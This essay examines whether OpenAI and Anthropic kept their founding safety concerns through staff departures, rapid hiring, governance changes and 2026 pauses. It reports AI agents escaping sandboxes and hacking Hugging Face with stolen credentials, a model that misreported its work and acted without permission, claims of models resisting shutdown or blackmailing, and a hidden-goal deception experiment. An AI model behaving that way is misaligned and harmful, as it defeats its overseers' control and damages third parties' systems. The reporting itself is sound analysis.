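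Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, resigned in the same week in May. By late August, Goldman had also reported the departures of John Schulman, one of the company's founders, and seven others: Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Miles Brundage followed in October and Lilian Weng, the safety lead, in November. Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards.

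| Left in 2024 | Person | Role | Stated reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI | Public criticism and policy advocacy |
| May | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | A new project that mattered to him personally | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May | Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | Long disagreement with leaders about priorities | Anthropic |
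| August | John Schulman | Co-founder and alignment lead | Wanted to focus on alignment and do technical work | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| October | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI Readiness | Could be more effective outside | Independent policy work |
| Late in the year | Rosie Campbell | Former head of Policy Frontiers | Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team | The same mission, from outside OpenAI |

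Leike became co-head of the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which an earlier group of former OpenAI employees had founded. Weng joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and Schulman moved there in February 2025. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to a California state senator to criticize OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models.

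None of the people in the table said they left because they had become less afraid of AI. Some may have changed their minds about particular dangers, but that does not explain the group's departures.

### One former employee's count

Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 of them remained by August 2024. He had left four months earlier but still had friends there. The figures are one critic's estimate and depend on what counts as AGI safety work. Kokotajlo said that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could do similar research.

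A loss of 14 of 30 people in about eight months is high by most standards. At the 13% annual turnover of the average Stanford start-up, the group would have lost two or three. If OpenAI's annual turnover had been 30%, the group would have lost about six. Selective exit is therefore likely, but unproven without a departure rate for the rest of the company. Dissolving a team also tends to drive people out, whatever they believe.

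OpenAI was meanwhile hiring quickly. It had about 770 employees at the time of the board crisis and reportedly about 1,700 by the autumn of 2024. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, AGI safety staff fell from 3.9% of the company to 0.9%. Growth alone would have reduced their share to 1.8%, so hiring and departures contributed about equally to the decline. The dates of the staff counts and Kokotajlo's figures match only roughly. The figures also don't measure beliefs, and engineers on other teams may have been just as worried about losing control of AI.

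A smaller group had similar losses. OpenAI's December 2023 post announcing grants for outside research on superalignment credited ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff. By May 2024 only three of them still worked at OpenAI, and one of those, Burns, had left by the end of August.

### What became of the safety teams

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to find a way to keep systems more intelligent than people in line with human values. According to press accounts, including Transformer's, OpenAI promised the team 20% of its total computing power. If the promise covered only the computers OpenAI had at the time, the team's share would have shrunk quickly as the company bought more.

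In the Superalignment team's first published experiment, the older and weaker GPT-2 stood in for human supervisors, and GPT-4 stood in for the superhuman system they would have to supervise. Tech.co reported the outcome under the headline "OpenAI's Attempts to Stop Future AI Going Rogue Has Had Mixed Results". Five months later, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

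The AGI Readiness team, where Brundage was senior adviser, shut down in the autumn. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes Campbell's farewell message, in which she wrote that she had always cared about safe and beneficial AGI but could now pursue it "more effectively externally".

OpenAI's Preparedness team outlasted Superalignment. OpenAI had set it up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its most advanced models in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three of these mainly concern misuse, and loss of control falls chiefly under autonomy, so Preparedness leaned towards a different threat model from Superalignment's.

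The leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness team was also unstable. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team, returning to coding after years in management. OpenAI then spread the work over several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose leaders serve one-year terms, in charge of safety governance. A new head of preparedness arrived early in 2026.

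In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who ran the safety systems group, left as OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. They may, but a team inside a research division depends on that division's head for its budget, and OpenAI had also described the end of its Superalignment team as integration.

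Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, announced that month that he was leaving after almost nine years. He said he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier laboratory. But by 2026, departures were also common on the commercial side. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga de ejecutivos* (2026) lists Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, who had stayed for eight months. Kevin Weil left in April 2026. In 2024, Goldman had cited his hiring as chief product officer as part of the shift towards products. A list of safety staff who left in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that they were leaving disproportionately.

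### What the leavers blamed

Leike complained most directly that other priorities had displaced safety work. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. In his view, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He objected to how the company allocated computing power and attention, but didn't accuse his colleagues of dismissing the danger. He had led the team that lost out, which may have biased his account, and outsiders cannot check how much computing power it received.

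Kokotajlo agreed that people who focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He described a chilling effect on those who wanted to publish research about the risks, because communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish. He also thought the majority's opinion and people's incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable inside the company. This second influence is closer to dilution, because once most staff think it would be good for humanity if their company won the race, newcomers will tend to learn that view.

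However, hiring is probably not the root cause. Altman and Brockman, who led the move towards products, had been there from the beginning. New employees may have supported the change and made it easier, as the letter during the board crisis suggests, but they did not choose the strategy. Commercial pressure is a more plausible cause, since the models became so expensive that OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars from investors.

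Disillusionment among longtime staff could explain only some of the departures. Sutskever and Schulman were founders, but Kokotajlo had joined in 2022. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 "in some sense" a betrayal of its 2022 plan, which was to test for long-term dangers, obtain voluntary commitments from companies, and use the results as a model for legislation. The understanding he thought the company had broken therefore dated from seven years after its founding. Achiam, who had worked there far longer than Kokotajlo, stayed until 2026. It is impossible to say whether veterans left at a higher rate without knowing how long everyone who stayed had worked there.

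Distrust of particular leaders is a separate explanation for the departures, because a researcher with an adequate budget might still refuse to rely on the chief executive's word. Kokotajlo had doubts before the board crisis, but the removal of the three directors "sealed the deal" for him, and he thought Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power since. He said he resigned over how the company would behave in future, so a larger safety team might not have kept him.

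Better offers may have influenced those who joined rivals. Schulman said that he did not leave over a lack of support for alignment research, and he stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. Money does not explain Kokotajlo's departure well, because he gave up shares in OpenAI to remain free to criticize it. Brundage wanted to be independent of the industry.

Public statements by the staff who left are an incomplete record of their views. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred departing staff from criticizing the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024, after press reports about them. People who left earlier and said nothing may therefore have been content, cautious or bound by an agreement. Praise is also hard to interpret. When Sutskever resigned, he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe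 AGI, and he may well have believed it. The record can also overrepresent criticism, because people with a grievance have more reason to speak.

Altman and Brockman answered Leike within days. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and that delaying a release to meet the company's safety standard was acceptable. A spokesperson later told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". The company had a commercial reason to keep these researchers, because some of the best methods for stopping current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people working on AGI safety.

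### The pauses of 2026

Two years later, OpenAI did delay its work over safety. In July 2026 a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could use suitable tools to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards.

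Later that month another agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relays the explanation that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. The model could complete harder tasks on its own than earlier models could, but it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, proceeded with work without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services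 even when doing so might be unsafe.

OpenAI gave something up in both decisions, but the sacrifice was limited. GPT-6 Astra was already out, OpenAI had added two more models to its range the week before, and a spokesperson promised others soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A model that misreports its own work is also a defective product, so a company might hold it back without considering catastrophe.

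Within days of shelving the model, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Its research leaders said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

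Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, but the researchers' letter is also evidence about OpenAI after 2024. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes passages in which they recalled that, until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organizations. The researchers had little reason to flatter OpenAI. If they were right, the founding view had not been completely displaced, because people who held something like it could still argue for it inside the company two years after Superalignment ended.

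One explanation for the 2026 decisions is that the founding view had survived. Two of the founders were still in charge, and their public warnings returned to old themes. In a September post described by The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of the future, or power could concentrate in one person or company. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control.

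OpenAI also still feared a race, but its remedy had changed. In 2018 it promised to stand aside unilaterally. In 2026 it asked every laboratory to accept shared limits, so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In another 2026 post, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called for the ability to slow development when necessary. But the company had not scaled back its ambitions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, the same post made building an automated AI researcher one of the company's main goals.

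The timing fits better with a view that formed, or at least hardened, in response to the incidents. Altman's principles of April 2026 mentioned alignment and the possible need to stop and solve safety problems, but they gave much more space to access, prosperity and freedom for users. The calls for limits came after agents had escaped and concentrated on the problems those agents had exposed, such as whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. In the post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that support for such limits was "not a natural position for me". A founder who had held this view steadily since 2015 would probably have put it differently.

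Outside pressure best explains the new inspection arrangements. In November OpenAI gave four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models and systems, and said this supported its commitments under a White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company around the same time, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The September pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came before both the accord and the lawsuit, but scrutiny had been growing since July, and executives may have acted partly to get ahead of it.

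The evidence better fits a company that changed its mind after the incidents than one guided all along by its founding view. The founders expected to prevent dangers before they appeared, but OpenAI paused in September 2026 after an escape. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to the original aim, because the company acted on test results before releasing the model publicly. If OpenAI held back a profitable model over a predicted danger, when there had been no recent incident and little public attention, that would be much better evidence that the founding view had survived.

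## Anthropic from seven founders to more than 5,000 employees

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, a complaint that Leike and others repeated three years later. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, more than half of whom had joined since February. That year it dropped a promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind, then delayed training its next model anyway. The founders still control the company, so their own changes of mind and commercial pressure probably influenced these decisions more than the views of new staff did.

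### Why seven people left OpenAI

In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cites several unnamed former employees who said the group left OpenAI mainly because its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and did not seem trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* reports that Benjamin Mann, who left OpenAI for Anthropic at the same time, later said safety had not felt like the priority at the decisive moment.

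The founders were willing to build powerful AI. Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he wanted to build similar systems more carefully. Anthropic explained the plan in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023). The company expected rapid progress because models kept improving as developers trained them with more computing power, and it wrote that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It warned that such systems might pursue dangerous goals of their own or make mistakes when the stakes were high. Rapid progress might also disrupt employment and the balance of power between countries, and push developers into a careless race.

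Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the safety problem was. It might be easy, hard but solvable with a great deal of work, or unsolvable. If it proved unsolvable, the company saw its role as gathering the evidence and warning the world not to build advanced AI systems. A later change of mind about the danger would therefore not by itself break with the founding view.

Amodei was more definite in private. In a 2022 memo that later appeared in court records, he put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces part of the Washington Post article that reported the memo.

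Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an experiment from July 2023 that followed from this threat model. Evan Hubinger's team was building a version of Anthropic's Claude with a visible goal, such as answering helpfully, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply the standard training companies use to make models behave well, and check whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned Hubinger not to assume that it would. Hubinger replied that if training removed the deception, the team might not have tried hard enough to create it.

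This research needed advanced models, and the founders argued that a company could lead on safety only by building them. Their strategy was therefore to compete with the laboratories they feared. This strategy is separate from the threat model, and some critics who accuse Anthropic of abandoning its founding view are objecting to the strategy, which the founders planned from the start.

Most early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many were effective altruists. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that more than half of the founding team lived at some point in one shared house in San Francisco. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had lived there with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell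 and joined Anthropic in 2025. So Anthropic in its first years probably resembled the hypothetical laboratory where nine in ten staff hold the founding view.

### Growth from 2,500 to 5,300 in under eight months

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic had about 2,500 employees. The prospectus for its stock market listing gave a figure of about 5,300 for the end of September, according to Zvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

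| Date | Staff | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 founders | Nolan |
| February 2026 | About 2,500 | Amodei, speaking to Patel |
| 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | The prospectus, as quoted by Zvi |
| November 2026 | More than 5,000 | Nolan |

At least 2,800 of the 5,300 employees, or 53%, had worked at Anthropic for less than eight months. The share is higher if Anthropic replaced anyone who left between February and September. The staff doubled about every seven months on average from 2021 to early 2026, and it grew at about the same pace during 2026. In the share model, such growth brings a company's views close to those of its recruits within about two years.

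Headcounts don't measure what those recruits believe. Some of them, including Leike and Schulman in 2024, came from OpenAI with strong views about the danger of AI. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*. These accounts are consistent with dilution, but they come from a few anonymous people.

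### The culture interview

Anthropic's main defence against dilution is a culture interview, which every candidate takes with an employee nominated for the task. Daniela Amodei has said the company has held one "since day one". An archived careers page from 2022 and the Washington Post's interviews with former employees confirm that even back-office and policy candidates took it in the early years.

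The best-known question seems to be newer. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about accepting lower revenue for safety, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions instead of a fixed script. Two former employees said the share-price question was not part of the interview in their time, but according to anonymous posts on Blind, a site where people discuss their employers, candidates were asked it in 2025. If these accounts are right, Anthropic added the question when its shares were becoming valuable enough to attract people who cared mainly about money.

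Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant had to read Amodei's essays about the good and bad futures AI could bring, according to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, which summarizes the Washington Post's reporting.

The reported questions select for people who would put a mission above money, and only indirectly for a threat model. Candidates who fear different catastrophes could all sincerely accept their stock becoming worthless, and so could someone who has no settled view but trusts Anthropic's leaders to know when to stop. The moral dilemma would not distinguish these candidates either, although the essays introduce them to Amodei's account of the dangers. The interview probably raises the share of recruits who take catastrophe seriously, but there is no public evidence of how much.

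It may also select for agreement with Amodei. An Anthropic hiring manager told a rejected candidate by text message that the interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to a screenshot that the Washington Post reviewed. The manager may have been joking to console the candidate. But if interviewers turn away people who doubt the company's strategy, the company loses some of the independent beliefs that helped March's simulated organization correct its errors.

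Applicants' financial incentives make their answers harder to trust. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for practice interviews with engineers from leading AI companies, and the share-price question has been in the news since August 2026. Candidates lose nothing by saying they would accept a hypothetical future loss. In a Blind post that future applicants can also learn from, one applicant reported honestly answering that a fall to zero would make them unhappy, which the interviewer did not seem to like.

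A good performance could bring a very large reward. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of Anthropic's first public shares. Early employees' larger stakes raise this average, so a recruit in late 2026 could expect much less, but still enough to make a few days of rehearsal worthwhile. Large stakes also give sincere believers a reason to find arguments against anything that would lower the share price.

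Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says rivals then become more interested in copying that practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the request but points out that candidates who want to fit in have a reason to name whatever practice Anthropic values. The same problem affects the culture interview.

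### Talks, memos and essays

After people join, Amodei tries to persuade them himself. He told Patel that he spends a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture. About every two weeks, he addresses the whole company at a meeting that staff jokingly call a "Dario Vision Quest". He also writes essays and long memos on the company's internal messaging system. Employees receive bound copies of his 14,000-word essay on the promise of AI.

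In the share model, fast growth creates a bottleneck because newcomers mostly meet other newcomers. These talks partly avoid it, since a chief executive can speak to 5,000 people as easily as to 50. But hearing a view in a talk is probably less persuasive than working beside someone who holds it, and the method depends heavily on Amodei. If he changed his mind, the same talks would spread his new view just as efficiently.

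The beliefs that spread this way go beyond the danger of AI. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos and found that insiders treat several beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. One former employee, who left in 2026 and spoke anonymously, described a pervasive feeling that acquiring more power was the responsible thing for Anthropic to do because it would use that power responsibly. Newcomers who absorb these beliefs may come to understand the founders' reasons for building AI better than their reasons for fearing it.

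Staff can apparently criticize the company in public, as Hubinger's reaction to a resignation in September showed. But this freedom has limits. According to Znews, a former employee told the Washington Post that Anthropic had dismissed someone it identified as the source of a leak about Amodei's views on Middle Eastern funding. Anthropic declined to comment.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic's founders also tried to protect its purpose through its ownership. By 2023 they had planned to hand control of the board to outside experts who would gain little from the company's financial success. The resulting Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

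The founders kept considerable power. All seven are members of a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust's powers don't commit it to a particular threat model. Abbe's statutes for Carl Zeiss, by contrast, named the kinds of business the firm could enter. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), describes its corporate purpose with the phrase "for the benefit of humanity", which doesn't refer to any danger. Trustees who thought the founders had exaggerated the risk could appoint directors who shared that view and still serve that purpose.

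Employees also get votes on a narrow set of issues through special shares. Zvi reports that these votes are almost entirely in proportion to the stock each person has pledged to charity. This rule gives more influence to people who have shown that they will give up money, which an interview answer can't show. But a pledge doesn't show what someone thinks about AI, since the money could go to fighting malaria.

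### The promise to pause

The clearest change at Anthropic is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of model capability and the safeguards required at each, which turned the founders' fear into a rule that Anthropic's managers would have to follow or openly break. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models become more capable before the safeguards are ready.

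Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

The exception reflects an argument close to the founding strategy. If several laboratories are about equally advanced, one that stops alone might only let less careful rivals take the lead. Amodei still made a similar argument in November, when he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that he believed people could build it safely. He also said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

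The promise mattered to critics because it applied even when competitors kept going. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the original policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". If so, some of them may have joined or stayed because of a commitment their employer later withdrew, like the start-up employees whose leaders changed the founding blueprint.

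The critics' reading is stronger here, because the exception would cover most situations in which keeping the promise might have seriously hurt Anthropic. Amodei has written that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that will pause only when it has a significant lead may almost never have to pause. Anthropic can reply that a promise it expected to break would have been worse than an honest but weaker one, but the change still gave managers much more discretion.

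The revision changed what Anthropic would do about the danger if other developers carried on. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% could support either version, so the revision does not show that the founders had become less afraid.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These steps were narrower than the pause in the 2023 policy, and Anthropic took them after the incidents.

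Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and most computationally demanding stage of building a model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said many executives and senior researchers privately feared that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade but used milder language with the press.

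Coxon's account does not fit a simple story of dilution, because he blamed the race between laboratories rather than ignorance of the danger among his colleagues. He said his colleagues trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He had joined Anthropic only that year, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, in Turkish, adds that he considered it arrogant for a private company to take such a gamble on everyone's behalf, and thought that warning signs such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories more achievable.

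*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, by then head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this decade at more than 10%. Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Chief executives rarely say this about an employee who has just accused the company of gambling with human lives. His response is also good evidence that the founding threat model was still held at the top of Anthropic and by at least part of its research staff.

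Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower improvement in AI models. He said his position had hardened because AI systems were starting to help build their successors, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that in six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults might infect computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

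Amodei also explained why he had not supported slowing down in 2023. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, he wrote that models were then too limited for researchers to seriously study deception, manipulation or loss of control. By 2026 researchers could learn far more from existing models, so an extra year or two would be more useful. This is a specific reason for changing his position, and the relevant facts had changed. The new position also suited Anthropic, which had spent those three years catching up with OpenAI and by 2026 could propose limits from near the front of the field.

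The essay set out three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators access similar to its own employees', companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that the evaluators would check Anthropic's training methods as well as its finished models. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis but rejected his conclusion by making any real slowdown depend on others.

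The evaluators' access has since fallen short of the promise, according to Zvi, because the laboratories still want to protect their intellectual property.

### The listing and the delayed model

Anthropic published its prospectus in late October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81 billion. A listing is one of the later sensitive periods that Marquis and Tilcsik describe, because it brings new owners and new rules. Anthropic's new shareholders have little say, but employees can now see every day how a decision affects the value of their stakes.

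In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A founders' letter listed four kinds of danger: misuse, loss of control, abuse by authoritarian governments, and economic disruption.

A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes, because lawyers encourage companies to disclose every conceivable risk so that investors cannot complain later. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common, but Anthropic's was still long. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* counts about 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of an early version, compared with 38 of 277 pages for SpaceX, which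 owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic also wrote that its models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission is more informative than the length, because the limitation is a central worry in the loss-of-control threat model and a company that had forgotten its founding concerns would be unlikely to volunteer it.

Zvi read the same document as an attempt to sound like a normal company. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment as mostly routine, and understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. He also found that the core business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. On this reading, Amodei's pitch to investors centered on the same process he had named in September as a reason to slow down.

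On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. It also began a trial in which any newly trained model that advances the state of the art may not help develop more capable successors for its first 14 days.

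According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes Amodei's essay at length, no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October.

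If Amodei's account is accurate, the delay is stronger evidence for the founding view than OpenAI's pause in September, which followed an escape. Anthropic acted before a model existed, without a new incident and without waiting for its competitors. But it may have given up little. Small-scale research continued, and a later start does not necessarily mean a later release. Anthropic's shares closed that day about 26% above their offering price, so investors do not seem to have been very worried. The decision also came after a summer of incidents, when any leading laboratory had reasons to appear careful.

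### The break with the safety community

More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, demanding a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its founding vision and had tried to show that it was possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety too.

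The disagreement had been growing for some time. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he warned about the dangers of AI but criticized "doomerism", which he described as a quasi-religious way of thinking about them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi accused him of caricaturing people who were more worried than he was. A month later, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi observed that the long interview had hardly touched on alignment.

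The growing distance between Anthropic and the community may partly reflect a change in the community's views. Zvi found the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, and thought readers should already have taken the company's commitment to racing into account. The founders had told Vox in 2023 that they needed to build advanced models. As those models became more powerful, people who had tolerated the strategy may have concluded that it was now too dangerous, even though it had not changed. However, the critics have a good case that Anthropic did change its position when it withdrew its promise to pause.

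Some opponents instead distrust Anthropic because they think talk of catastrophe is good for its business. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued in response to the November essay that rules for the most advanced laboratories would let established companies shut out newcomers. A commercial motive may explain why a company would ask for regulation, but it explains less well why the company would delay its own next model before any regulation required it.

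### Did new staff change the company?

Recent hiring is unlikely to have caused the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, because more than half of the staff counted in September joined after version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Anthropic had already been growing quickly, so many of its 2,500 employees at the time were also fairly new, and their views may have made the decision easier. But no public account describes staff pressing for the change, and the founders were in charge when the company made it.

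The company's warnings became stronger during 2026, whereas dilution among its leaders would probably have made them milder. In June Amodei wrote that the risks of AI had become undeniable, and that serious dangers from AI acting on its own might not be far behind those in cybersecurity and biology. Three months later he called for slower progress. Some of this may be for show, but he had less reason to exaggerate the danger when he was about to sell shares.

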